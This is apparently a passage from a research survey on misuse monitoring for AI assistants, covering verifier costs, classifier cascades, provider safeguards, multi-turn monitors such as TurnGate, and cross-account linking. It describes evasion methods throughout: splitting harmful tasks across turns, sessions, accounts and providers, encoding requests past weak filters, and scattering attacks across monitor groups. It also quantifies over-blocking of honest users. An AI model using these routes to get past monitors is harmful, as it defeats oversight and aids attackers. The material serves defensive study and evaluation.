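The argument doesn't transfer directly to Thota and colleagues' verifier. Choi and colleagues assume identical agents that answer the same question and treat one another's answers as votes, whereas the verifier's two analysts answer different questions, and one can point to evidence that the other overlooked, as with draft B. Adding a second round raised F1 from 0.901 to 0.927, which is consistent with the analysts learning from each other's evidence. The gain could also come from the extra computation, since no version let each analyst reconsider without reading the other's report.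 *Beyond Self-Critique* (2026) warns that agents built on one model may drift into superficial agreement, so the second round could also do harm.

*When Debate Helps* (2026) uses a judge only when the agents' final votes are tied, which with two analysts would mean whenever they disagree. In Thota and colleagues' component test, the analysts disagreed on about 24% of harmful exchanges and 18% of legitimate ones that looked risky. An operator could therefore skip the Judge for roughly four exchanges in five, though both analysts would still have to read every exchange.

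## Deciding which exchanges get the expensive check

The two-analyst verifier was more accurate than any single model in its tests, but it is slower and uses more tokens. Thota and colleagues measured the speed and token use of four versions, all running on the same underlying model.

| Version | Seconds per exchange | Tokens per exchange | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, direct answer | 1.12 | 690 | 0.838 |
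| One model reasoning step by step | 1.43 | 920 | 0.861 |
| Two analysts and a Judge, one round | 2.02 | 1,280 | 0.901 |
| Full verifier, two rounds | 2.81 | 1,740 | 0.927 |

The full verifier takes about two and a half times as much time and as many tokens as a single pass. Each sequential step takes roughly a second. The one-round version has two such steps, because the analysts work in parallel before the Judge starts, and the full version has three. Checking starts only after the main model finishes its draft, so the user can't read the answer as the model writes it.

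The token counts are probably too low. A single pass over the request and draft uses 690 tokens, but the second round adds only 460, or 230 per analyst, even though each analyst has to read the request, the draft and the other analyst's report. The totals may leave out text that the models read more than once.

Even on the reported figures, running the full verifier on a million exchanges would use 1.74 billion tokens, mostly on recipes, spreadsheets and other clearly harmless requests. Thota and colleagues recommend it as a second stage for uncertain, high-risk or policy-sensitive exchanges, which means another method has to select those exchanges first.

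### What a cascade saves and what it can lose

The usual answer is a cascade, in which a cheap check reads all the traffic and escalates only suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. Two formulas describe the trade:

average cost = c₁ + e × c₂

recall = r₁ × r₂

Here c₁ and c₂ are the costs per exchange of the first and second stages, and e is the share of traffic that the first stage escalates. The first stage escalates a share r₁ of harmful exchanges, and the second stage blocks a share r₂ of those escalated.

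If an operator uses the single direct pass as the first stage and escalates 5% of traffic to the full verifier, the average exchange takes 690 + 0.05 × 1,740 = 777 tokens, less than half of what verifying everything would take. The first stage accounts for nearly 90% of those tokens, so a first stage that used fewer tokens would save far more than escalating less traffic.

The second formula limits the system's recall to r₁, since r₂ can't be more than 1. If the first stage escalates 90% of harmful exchanges and the verifier blocks 91.8% of those, the system catches 82.6%. A perfect verifier would raise this only to 90%, because it never receives the exchanges that the first stage has cleared for release.

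A false alarm in the first stage leads to one unnecessary run of the expensive check, while a miss can let a harmful answer reach the user. Operators therefore set the first-stage threshold low and accept many false alarms.

### A gate that cleared the wrong requests

Bayoumi and colleagues built a system of this kind and later abandoned it. A classifier, which they call a risk gate, scored each request before the main model answered. If the gate flagged a request, another model paraphrased it, and the system then wrapped the paraphrase in markers with an instruction to treat everything inside them as data (a defence called spotlighting). Cleared requests went to the main model with no added defence, so that the protection would not affect ordinary users.

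The researchers tested the gate on 300 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a standard test set. It cleared 116 of them, which produced 73% of all the successful attacks. The researchers concluded that such a gate is "bounded by its false negative rate" and removed it.

The published success rates allow an estimate of the damage the gate did. Bayoumi and colleagues tested two models but do not say which one the 73% describes, so the table applies the figure to each.

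| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks with no defence, of 300 | 102 | 65 |
| Successful attacks with the risk gate, of 300 | 79 | 44 |
| Of these, from the 116 cleared requests | about 58 | about 32 |
| Success rate if the defences had stopped every flagged request | 19% | 11% |
| Success rate with spotlighting on every request | 20% | 7% |
| Success rate with the final design, which has no gate | 10% | 4% |

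The gated system could not have matched plain spotlighting on Llama, and could barely have matched it on Qwen, even if its defences had worked perfectly on every request they were applied to. The comparison is less clean for the final design because it also checks the answer.

The gate cleared 39% of the harmful requests, and these were more likely to succeed than the ones it flagged. With no defence, about 50% of the cleared requests would have succeeded on Qwen, against about 24% of the flagged ones. On Llama, the figures are about 28% and 18%. This is probably because the main model often fails to recognise the same harmful requests that a classifier misses, and so answers them. The requests that the gate caught most easily were often ones that the model would have refused anyway.

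The gate flagged 61% of harmful requests, but only about 43% on Qwen and 51% on Llama of those that would have drawn a harmful answer from the undefended model. The lower figures are the relevant ones for an operator measuring r₁, and a test set of obviously harmful requests would not reveal them.

Without the gate, every request gets the added instructions, and false refusals on XSTest's safe but alarming requests are 10 points higher than with no defence on Qwen and 18 points higher on Llama. However, adding the instructions takes almost no computation, and the output check takes only one extra pass, in which the model reads its own answer and writes a single word. An operator therefore has little reason to limit the check to certain exchanges.

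### Anthropic's cascade

Cunningham and colleagues began with an exchange classifier that checked all traffic and used 50% more compute than the pair of classifiers it replaced. In their first cascade, a smaller language model screened traffic before a newer version of the exchange classifier. The small model used about a third as much compute as the large one. The researchers set its threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of the attacks in their internal test data, and it escalated about 10% of traffic to the large model.

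If the large classifier uses one unit of compute per exchange it checks, the formula gives an average of 1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units per exchange. Because the large classifier runs on only 10% of exchanges, the first stage accounts for 77% of the total, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report.

They then replaced the small model with their linear probe on the main model's activations, which costs next to nothing to run. The system now works like this:

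1. The probe scores the exchange continuously while the main model writes.
2. If the score stays below a threshold, the answer goes out on the probe's judgement alone.
3. If the score passes the threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5.
4. The system combines the two scores and stops the answer if the result is too high.

The final score is

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

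where positive scores point towards harm. Suppose a biology teacher's question contains enough technical vocabulary to give a probe score of +3. If the classifier recognises a school lesson and returns −5, the result is 1.65 − 2.25 = −0.6, which points towards release. A classifier score of −2 would give +0.75. With these weights, the classifier can overrule the probe, but only when it is the more confident of the two.

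The team ran the system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from 1 December 2025, as a shadow deployment that recorded its decisions without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, too much for it to be usable alone at that threshold. The second stage cleared more than 99% of those exchanges, so the whole system flagged 0.05% of traffic.

| System | Traffic reaching the large classifier | Compute, relative to the old pair | Share of production traffic refused |
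|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | No cascade | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | All | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade with a small model first | About 10% | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe first | About 5.5% | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Ignoring the probe's compute, the cost formula predicts a fall from 0.43 to 0.055, a factor of about eight, which matches the team's measurement. The cascade produced only part of the earlier 5.4-fold reduction between the second and third rows, since the newer large classifier alone contributed a factor of three.

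The cascade cut computation by more than 95% while refusals stayed roughly level. The final system's refusal rate was 0.05%, compared with 0.073% for Anthropic's own reconstruction of the original design, and the two systems that came in between refused less than the final one. Anthropic compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the original system, which suggests a much larger, sevenfold improvement than the reconstruction does.

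The flag rate doesn't measure how much harm the system missed, because nobody knows how many harmful exchanges were in the traffic. The evidence about misses comes from about 7,000 recorded exchanges with people trying to break earlier safeguards. On these, a probe cascade let fewer attacks through than a Haiku-based classifier that read every exchange, and it used about a hundredth of the compute. A cascade can beat its own second stage because the probe contributes to the final verdict and makes different mistakes from the classifier. The cascade can still catch only the attacks that the probe escalates, but the probe seems to have escalated a large share of them on this data. These attackers weren't trying to fool this probe, though, so the test doesn't show how far a targeted attacker could lower that share.

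Unlike the failed risk gate, which made one decision from the request alone before the main model ran, the probe makes a new decision at every token and uses the answer as well as the request. An attacker therefore has to keep the probe's score down for the whole exchange.

### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a first-stage monitor that screens by topic, scanning messages in every conversation for help with biological and chemical weapons or with cyberattacks.

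The first tier is a set of fast classifiers that check only whether the content concerns one of those fields. Some read the text and others read the main model's activations, and a flag from any one escalates the exchange to the second tier. The second tier is a language model trained to reason about safety. It assigns the answer to a category from a written list of threats, if one applies, and blocks the answer if that category is high-risk.

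A separate mechanism covers higher-risk uses. If the model's activations suggest it may be about to write something harmful, the system pauses the text on the user's screen and runs another check on it. The text then resumes or stops for good, so a false alarm only briefly delays an honest user's answer.

The advantage of testing for topic first is that a cover story about the user's purpose doesn't change the result. A question about growing a virus is about biology whether the user claims to be a student or a vaccine researcher, so an attacker has to hide the subject itself to get past the first tier. The drawback is that every biology student's homework goes to the second tier, which has to be accurate enough to let it through.

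This design would work poorly for phishing. Phishing emails have no single topic and can be about parcels, passwords, invoices or holidays. A filter broad enough to cover them all would escalate much of the ordinary office work people bring to an assistant.

GPT-5.6 had the same two tiers. In its system card, OpenAI published the monitor's recall on a deliberately difficult test set that mixed borderline cases from real traffic, conversations supplied by the company's investigators, and synthetic examples.

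| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on prompts | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Recall on generated answers | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall recall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

These figures describe both tiers together. The second tier can only catch harmful cases that the first tier escalates, so the first tier must have escalated at least 94.8% of them for biology and at least 80.6% for cybersecurity. The figures don't show which tier missed the rest.

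If "overall" means that the monitor caught the exchange in either the prompt or the answer, scanning both raised recall over scanning answers alone by about five points in biology but less than one point in cybersecurity. If the monitor's mistakes on prompts and answers had been independent, overall recall would have been about 99% in biology and 95% in cybersecurity. The cybersecurity cases it missed in the prompt were therefore mostly the same ones it missed in the answer, and a third look by a similar check would probably add little.

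GPT-6 Astra's safeguards are stricter than its predecessor's. In tests by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, as OpenAI reports them, the protected model refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. Harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones in real traffic, so an increase of that size affects a lot of people. The model and its safeguards both changed, so the monitor may not have caused either increase.

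### One million exchanges

Suppose a general assistant handles a hypothetical million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful and 50,000 are benign-sensitive requests, such as those for phishing-awareness training; these counts are invented. The operator runs the full verifier on every exchange, with the recall (0.918) and false positive rate (0.062) that Thota and colleagues measured. Assume, generously, that it never blocks an ordinary request.

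| Group | Exchanges | Blocked | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 92 | 8 |
| Legitimate but sensitive | 50,000 | 3,100 | 46,900 |
| Ordinary | 949,900 | 0 | 949,900 |

The verifier wrongly blocks only 0.31% of legitimate traffic, but that still amounts to about 34 legitimate requests for every scammer it stops. Of the 3,192 exchanges it blocks, 92 are harmful, a precision of 2.9%.

Most blocks are wrong because harmful exchanges are rare, and modest improvements to the verifier would not change that. For half of the blocks to be correct, the false positive rate on sensitive requests would have to fall from 6.2% to about 0.18%. Precision would be 23% if the traffic contained 1,000 harmful exchanges and 75% if it contained 10,000. The result also depends on the assumption about ordinary requests, where an error rate of only 0.1% would add 950 false blocks.

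A cascade would greatly reduce this system's token use but do little to reduce false blocks. Suppose a first stage escalates 55,000 exchanges, including 95 of the harmful ones and all of the sensitive ones. The verifier's token use falls from 1.74 billion to about 96 million. The verifier then blocks about 87 harmful exchanges and the same 3,100 legitimate ones, because the requests that the first stage escalates are also the hardest for the verifier to classify. To reduce the false blocks, the first stage would have to recognise a genuine staff exercise, which is the task the operator added the verifier to do.

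The full verifier is still worth using. A single direct pass, with a recall of 0.821 and a false positive rate of 0.137, would catch 82 harmful exchanges and block 6,850 legitimate ones. The full verifier would catch 10 more harmful exchanges and block 3,750 fewer legitimate ones, so on these numbers it mainly benefits honest users. Running it only on the sensitive and harmful exchanges, as the cascade does, takes about 14,000 extra tokens for each honest user spared, compared with 280,000 if it runs on all the traffic.

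With precision this low, operators should not treat a block as proof of bad intent. Suspending an account after a single block would punish an honest user almost every time. A general answer without the risky details, or a brief pause for a second check, does less damage when the verdict is wrong.

### Why a weaker filter can't catch everything

Better training can improve a first stage, but there are theoretical reasons to think that some attacks will always get past a filter with much less computing power than the model it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves limits for request filters and for answer filters.

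The first result is that some language models have no efficient prompt filter. An attacker can easily construct requests that make such a model behave harmfully and that are "computationally indistinguishable" from harmless ones. This term from cryptography means that no program within the allowed computing budget can tell the two kinds apart noticeably better than by guessing. The second result is that filtering the model's outputs is also computationally intractable in a natural setting.

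Suppose a request is encoded so that decoding it takes a lot of computation. The main model has enough compute to decode it, but a filter that must run on every message with very little compute does not. The filter can't distinguish an encoded harmful request from an encoded harmless one, so it must either block both or release both.

Several conditions limit what follows for a working system:

- The first result covers *efficient* filters. A cheap first stage fits that description, but a check with as much computing power as the main model may not.
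- It states that such models exist. It does not establish that any particular commercial model is one of them.
- Like other results about computational indistinguishability, it depends on the assumption that certain cryptographic problems are hard to solve. Most cryptographers accept this, but nobody has proved it.
- It shows that some attacks will get through, with no estimate of how many or how often.

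An operator could also refuse every request containing text that the filter can't interpret. Few people send an assistant such text, so this might block few legitimate requests. It would not help if attackers found disguises that resembled common kinds of traffic, such as ordinary computer code.

The scattered requests that got past Anthropic's old input classifier were a practical example of the problem. Cunningham and colleagues found that these attacks often became detectable once the model started to answer, because it tended to reassemble the request in its reply. A weaker classifier could then read the reassembled request without having to piece it together itself.

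This suggests that a check that uses little compute could borrow the main model's abilities. An activation probe takes this further by reading the model's activations, which may already represent what the request means. The result about prompt filters doesn't obviously apply to the probe, because the probe uses information beyond the prompt. Ball and colleagues similarly argue that an aligned system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgement.

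A probe, however, can only compute a weighted sum of the model's activations. The model may correctly interpret a disguised request without representing the harm in a form that such a sum can detect.

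## Harm spread over several turns or sessions

A scammer building a phishing site can ask an assistant for a sign-in page, then a password-reset email, then code that sends email to a list of addresses. Web developers ask for all of these, and the answers are harmful only in combination, so it is reasonable to release each one when it is judged alone. A threshold strict enough to block the separate answers would also block them for developers.

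*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) measured how much it helps an attacker to split a harmful project into steps. The study tested two projects, a phishing kit and an incendiary device, on nine models in 1,080 runs. A run counted as a success if it produced at least half of the items on a checklist. The average success rate was 18.7% when the whole project arrived in one message, 26% when the steps arrived as successive turns of one conversation, and 37.4% when each step went to a fresh session. Refusals also became rarer among the failed runs, so the models probably had more trouble recognising the harmful project. Splitting gave little or no advantage against two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4.

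Classifiers outside the model have the same problem. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama Guard 3 on single prompts. Its AUC (0.5 is equivalent to guessing) was 0.71 for ordinary jailbreaks and 0.60 for pieces of split tasks. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these figures to 0.89 and 0.76.

Checking one step at a time works better for agents, which use tools such as email and a web browser, than for chat assistants. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested monitors at thresholds that allowed false alarms on up to 10% of harmless tasks. A monitor that saw only the agent's current message flagged 78% of harmful tasks split into parts, and monitors that also saw the history flagged about 95%. An agent usually has to do something visibly harmful in the end, such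 as sending stolen data, whereas a chat assistant may supply only harmless-looking parts.

### Malicious code in pieces

*MOCHA* (Wahed, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of malicious coding requests covering 13 kinds of malware, such as ransomware and keyloggers (programs that record what someone types). Language models used 387 short descriptions of malicious aims to write 1,821 single requests, 5,430 disguised versions of them and 3,601 conversations. Each conversation splits a malicious task into up to five subtasks. At every turn, the conversation so far is labelled benign, slightly suspicious, highly suspicious or malicious.

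The models tested, nearly all from 2024 or earlier, refused harmful requests much less often when they were spread over a conversation than when they were made in a single message. The refusal rate was 54 percentage points lower for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, 45 points lower for GPT-4o and 37.5 points lower for Claude 3 Haiku. Fine-tuning the Qwen model on MOCHA's training data raised its average refusal rate on the two test sets from 49.0% to 79.8%, while its score on standard programming exercises barely changed (80.1% to 79.3%).

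That result does not cover the most important users here, developers with legitimate requests for encryption or remote access. Every request in MOCHA's test sets is malicious, and the programming exercises have nothing to do with security, so a model that refused all of these developers could still score well on both. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of 13 such datasets, also reports that MOCHA includes no measure of agreement among its human reviewers.

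### Three ways to keep track

| Remedy | What the operator stores | Main cost | Legitimate users most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the whole conversation | The transcript, while the conversation is open | Reading a growing text at every turn | People who discuss a sensitive subject at length |
| Keep a running risk state | A score or short summary for each open conversation | A small check at every turn, and recorded attacks for setting the threshold | People with long conversations or one alarming early turn |
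| Link sessions or accounts | Past scores, extracts or lists of outputs, tied to an identity or a group of similar requests | Long-term storage, searching, occasional review by a language model, and loss of privacy | Professionals whose ordinary work includes most of the parts |

According to *SoK* (2026), a review of multi-turn jailbreaks, a check needs the session's history if the harm builds up in one dialogue, and needs to link sessions if the attacker uses a new session for each part of the task.

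Reading the whole conversation at every turn takes more computation as the conversation grows. If each of 20 turns adds 500 tokens, reading each turn once takes 10,000 tokens, while rereading everything at every turn takes 105,000. A monitor can avoid most of this repeated work by storing its earlier computations, but that uses memory.

*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports that harmful conversations are easiest to detect from a model's activations when the model has read the full conversation. Removing the earlier turns, or combining them into a single message, generally made detection worse. Detection was also weaker early in an attack than late, which is a problem for an operator who wants to act before the last part is delivered.

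A judge that reads the whole conversation also needs to distinguish a conversation that is heading towards harm from an answer that is harmful. On the five-point scale in *TRACE* (2026), a conversation scores at least 3 if its turns together point towards harm, even when the current request is harmless. It scores at least 4 if a natural, helpful answer to the current request would contain harmful material. An operator could monitor conversations that score 3 and block only those that score 4 or higher.

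A running risk state reduces the conversation to a number. Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Conf-Guard*, compute a safety score after each turn and end the conversation once the score falls to a threshold. They set the threshold using *n* recorded attacks, each labelled with the turn at which it succeeded. To guarantee that the system will stop at least a share γ of future attacks in time, they choose the most lenient threshold for which

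recorded attacks stopped in time ≥ γ × (n + 1)

For a 95% guarantee with 199 recorded attacks, the threshold must stop 190 of them. With fewer than 19, no threshold meets the condition, so the system has to end every conversation before the first answer.

The guarantee holds only if future attacks come from the same mix as the recorded ones, so it fails when attackers change their approach. It also doesn't protect honest users from being stopped. Zhang and colleagues point out that a system that always stops satisfies it trivially.

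When a check runs at every turn, the chance of a false alarm grows with the length of the conversation. If each harmless turn has an independent 1% chance of setting off an alarm, a 20-turn conversation has about an 18% chance of being cut off.

### The turn at which harm becomes possible

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, define a more precise target for a monitor they call TurnGate. It reads the conversation, the latest request and the draft answer before the user sees the draft. It should block at the closing turn:

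t* = the first turn at which the conversation, including the draft answer, would be enough for a capable person to achieve the harmful goal

If no turn qualifies, t* is infinite and the monitor should release everything. Suppose that a user is building a sign-in system and the assistant drafts these five answers:

| Turn | What the draft would add | Effect of stopping here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A sign-in page in a company's style | Blocks a developer redesigning an employer's site |
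| 2 | A password-reset email that links to the page | Blocks the same developer partway through a routine job |
| 3 | Code that sends the email to a list of customers | Still blocks the developer, and the parts can't yet steal anything |
| 4 | Code that forwards customers' passwords to an outsider | Prevents the theft, and the developer already has the legitimate parts |
| 5 | Neater formatting | Useless, because the scammer already has a working kit |

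Turn 4 is the closing turn only because of what the draft answer contains. If the assistant had answered the fourth request with a standard, secure way to handle passwords, the conversation would still be harmless and the monitor should release the answer. A monitor that reads only the requests can't distinguish these two cases.

*THRD* (2026) checks each answer after the user has received it, and the verdict affects only the next turn. The reasoning is that a single answer rarely completes a harmful task. But when a task is spread over several turns, the last answer does complete it. If that answer comes at turn 4, even a correct verdict that takes effect at turn 5 is too late to block it.

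### How TurnGate learns when to stop

Shen and colleagues built the Multi-Turn Intent Dataset (MTID) to provide conversations with known closing turns, where the conversation first contains enough to achieve a harmful goal. They started with 200 harmful and 200 harmless questions in each of two fields, chemistry and cybersecurity. An automated attacker pursued each harmful goal by asking a commercial model innocent-looking questions, adapting to its replies and backing up after refusals. After each draft reply, a judge model assessed whether the conversation was now sufficient for the goal. The conversation ended at the first turn judged sufficient, and that turn became its label. A second model then checked the turn and confirmed that the conversation had been insufficient one turn earlier.

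The researchers ran the same program on the harmless questions, which share technical vocabulary with the harmful ones. MTID has 20 conversations per question, or 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless in total. The researchers kept 15% of the questions for testing, which gives about 1,200 test conversations of each kind. These come from only 60 harmful and 60 harmless questions, so the results are less certain than the number of conversations suggests.

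TurnGate is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and writes a single token as its verdict. Training rewards and penalises its decisions as follows:

| | Release the draft | Block the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, before the closing turn | Reward | Penalty, which can shrink as the closing turn approaches |
| Attack, at the closing turn | Penalty for a miss | Reward |
| Harmless conversation | Reward | Penalty |

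In the first stage, the model learns the correct verdict for each turn, with more weight on turns that carry a larger reward or penalty. In the second stage, it learns from the recorded conversations by reinforcement learning, which also counts later outcomes towards earlier decisions.

The next table compares TurnGate with other monitors on the test conversations. All figures are percentages.

| Monitor | Harmless conversations left alone | Attacks missed | Attacks stopped too early | Attacks stopped at the closing turn |
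|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.2, reading requests and answers | 82.6 | 78.7 | 7.3 | 13.9 |
| GPT-5.2, reading only requests | 64.8 | 41.2 | 29.6 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on one label per conversation | 60.9 | 8.9 | 62.9 | 28.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, TurnGate's first stage only | 84.0 | 37.9 | 27.8 | 34.3 |
| TurnGate | 83.4 | 17.7 | 40.9 | 41.4 |

Llama Guard let through almost everything, even though it received the full history. Access to the conversation is therefore not enough if the classifier was trained to detect a single harmful message. The model trained on one label per conversation missed the fewest attacks, but it interrupted 39% of harmless conversations, compared with 17% for TurnGate. Labels for individual turns seem to account for much of that difference.

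Reinforcement learning mostly made the monitor quicker to block attacks, with almost no increase in blocked harmless conversations. Misses fell by 20.2 percentage points, while early stops rose by 13.1 points and exact stops by 7.1. Among the attacks that the monitor stopped, the share stopped at the right turn fell from 55% to 50%. Shen and colleagues attribute the improvement to more accurate decisions about the closing turn, which is only partly right.

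Stopping a real attacker early counts as an error only because an honest user might have followed the same path up to that turn. TurnGate interrupted 17% of the harmless conversations in MTID, which is more direct evidence of the effect on honest users. That rate is high, but those conversations were designed to resemble attacks, and TurnGate would probably interrupt ordinary ones less often.

Specialised monitors did much better. A version trained and tested only on chemistry interrupted 2.6% of harmless conversations and missed 11.8% of attacks. For cybersecurity, the figures were 7.1% and 20.8%. An operator that can tell which field a conversation belongs to might therefore prefer one monitor per field. But each version did badly outside its own field. The chemistry version missed half of the cybersecurity attacks, and the cybersecurity version interrupted 26% of harmless chemistry conversations.

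TurnGate also became less effective over repeated rounds against a live attacker that adapted to its blocks. The attack success rate rose from 26% after one round of five attempts to just under 68% after five rounds. With a version of Intention Analysis, the two-step prompting method that starts by identifying the user's goal, the rate was about 77% after five rounds.

Two test conversations show monitors missing harm and blocking harmless answers. In the first, a user moves from general questions about securing cryptocurrency payments to building a phishing site. TurnGate blocked the third answer. The GPT-5.2 monitor that read only requests blocked the second, apparently because the word "phishing" appeared in a question about defences, and two other monitors blocked nothing. The third request openly names the phishing site, so a competent check of that exchange alone should also have caught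 it. In the second conversation, about the sociology of drug trafficking, TurnGate released all three answers, while the other three monitors each blocked one.

Monitors for agents also tend to raise the alarm too early. Pramod and colleagues counted a monitor as successful only if its first alarm came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful goal. The best monitor succeeded on about half of the split tasks and the worst on 14%. They failed mostly because they flagged preparatory steps. When the agent refused to take what would have been its first harmful step, most of the models used as monitors still flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations.

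### Linking sessions and accounts

An attacker can escape all of these monitors by opening a new conversation for each part of a harmful task. The simplest response is to keep a record for each account. In their benchmark of covert misuse, Brown and colleagues store up to 30 of an account's most suspicious prompts, and a language model rereads them whenever a new one arrives. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, this raised the AUC from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for accounts. Storing the most suspicious prompts works better than storing the latest ones, because an attacker can use harmless requests to push older prompts out of a record of the latest ones. Attackers who mixed in many harmless requests could still increase false alarms considerably.

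Isak and Dressman store a checklist for each account instead. Experts first list the parts that each kind of attack requires. After every session, a language model reads the assistant's outputs and ticks off any listed parts they contain. The system flags the account once a set fraction of the parts for any one attack is ticked off. It doesn't consider the user's stated reasons, so a cover story doesn't prevent a flag.

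On 336 test scenarios, checking each session separately caught 44.6% of attacks, with a precision of 96.2%. Magnet caught 75.0%, and its F1 of 84.0% implies a precision of about 95%. Picking out an account's 20 most suspicious messages and judging them together caught 72.0%, so most of Magnet's gain comes from linking sessions rather than from its checklist. Magnet can't detect an attack that no expert has listed.

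Ticks on the checklist never expire, which helps against a patient attacker but can also count against professionals. Over a year, a freelance web developer might produce a sign-in form, an email template and hosting instructions for three different clients, and end up with the same ticks as a scammer. The harmless test sessions came from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and from failed attacks, so the test probably included few accounts like the developer's.

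Attackers can also use several accounts. In a 2025 case, they split intrusions against thirty targets into innocent-looking tasks for Anthropic's coding agent, and Anthropic identified the operation only later by combining evidence from separate sessions. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, cite this case as the reason for a monitor that links similar work across accounts while it is happening:

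1. A standard monitor scores each new request for suspicion.
2. The system converts the request and its context into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and adds it to the group of past requests that it most resembles.
3. Each group keeps its most suspicious members, whichever accounts they came from.
4. If the new request looks suspicious or its group has accumulated enough evidence, a language model reads the related requests together and allows or refuses the new one.

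Comparing a request with a summary of each group takes much less computation than comparing it with every past request, and it adds almost no delay for about 99% of traffic. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8% of attacks while refusing something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor caught 55% at the same false positive rate. An attack counted as caught if the system refused any one of its harmful requests, so some attackers counted as caught may have finished their work.

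The monitor would still interrupt many honest users. At a rate of 1.47%, it would interrupt about 400 of the 27,200 harmless conversations in a stream that also contains 272 harmful ones. The test policy also banned the hacking exercises that security students practise on. Brown and colleagues adopted this rule to get realistic test tasks and do not recommend it, but students and professional testers would be the most likely to suffer from such a monitor because their requests resemble both an attacker's and one another's.

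Six people who could see the monitor's scores and groupings then attacked it for two months. They found that describing related tasks in different terms could scatter an attack across several groups, and that ambiguous requests stayed in the groups too long and caused false alarms. The researchers changed the design to reduce both problems, but they report that a determined attacker can still hide evidence. The monitor also did better than expected at catching ordinary jailbreaks, because people who try variations of the same attack leave similar requests behind even when they change accounts.

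### What no provider can see

A company can link accounts only within its own records, and the attacker's plan may never appear there. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run privately) had the full objective and sent narrow tasks to GPT-5.2. The open model solved none of a set of difficult security tasks by itself, but 37% to 40% with GPT-5.2's help. The company that runs GPT-5.2 would see only the narrow tasks.

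The benchmark of covert misuse uses a similar division of labour. GPT-5 correctly answered only 1.3% of 50 dangerous biology questions when asked directly, mainly because it refused. When a small open model split up the questions and combined GPT-5's answers to the parts, it got 50.6% right. The small model alone did little better than guessing, though the researchers had removed questions that weak models could usually answer.

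An attacker can also divide the work among several companies. Suppose a phishing kit has four parts and each company flags an account that has collected three. If the scammer gets two parts from one company, one from another and the last from a model run at home, neither company's count reaches three. Lowering the limit to two would flag every developer who asked for a sign-in page and a reset email. Isak and Dressman did not test this kind of attack, but they expect it to succeed more often than the ones they tested, because the attacker could send each part to whichever model is worst at recognising it.

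This also undermines the idea of a closing turn. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the point at which a conversation gives an attacker enough to cause harm depends on what the attacker already knows. If the scammer already has the password-stealing code from elsewhere, an ordinary sign-in page could complete the kit, and nothing in the conversation would show that.

At least one attacker has already switched to an uncensored model partway through a job, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions*, which describes prompt logs that Cisco Talos recovered from attackers' computers. Companies could find some work split between models by sharing records about their users, but this would considerably reduce users' privacy. They would still have no record of work done on a model that runs on the attacker's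 own computer.

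## When the user claims a legitimate purpose

A freelance developer whose account looks like a scammer's could tell the assistant what the work is for, but a scammer could give the same explanation. An operator can infer a user's purpose from the wording and history of the request, accept the user's stated purpose, or verify it against something outside the conversation, such as a photo ID, a business register or a professional certificate.

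Intent checks infer the user's purpose, so they can catch a cover story only if it doesn't match the request. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask it, and so might somebody trying to alter a virus so that it escapes the immune system. A classifier that receives the same text from both will treat them alike, so it must be wrong about one of them. Earlier messages in the conversation don't prove which of them is asking, because the user wrote those too.

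### What a claim is worth

When requests are identical, the operator can only choose a policy for everyone who sends them. Let *q* be the share of senders who mean harm, *H* the damage from helping one of them, and *B* the benefit from helping one honest user. Releasing the answer does more good than harm when

q × H < (1 − q) × B

Suppose 1,000 people ask for the same realistic password-reset email, and 50 of them are scammers. Suppose also that helping one honest user does one unit of good and helping one scammer does 30 units of damage. Releasing the email to everyone would then do 950 units of good and 1,500 units of damage, so the operator should block it. To justify releasing it, the operator needs evidence that honest users provide more often than scammers do. The next table uses invented numbers to compare two kinds of evidence, a stated purpose and a credential.

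| Group | Honest users | Scammers | Scammers' share | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 950 | 50 | 5% | Block |
| Says it is for a staff exercise | 855 | 45 | 5% | Block |
| Holds a credential | 570 | 1 | 0.2% | Release |
| Holds no credential | 380 | 49 | 11% | Block |

The claim doesn't help distinguish honest users from scammers here, because 90% of both groups make it. Anyone can type it, and scammers learn quickly which claims work. The credential is useful because few scammers can get one. But it also leaves the 380 honest users who don't have one in a group with more than twice the original share of scammers.

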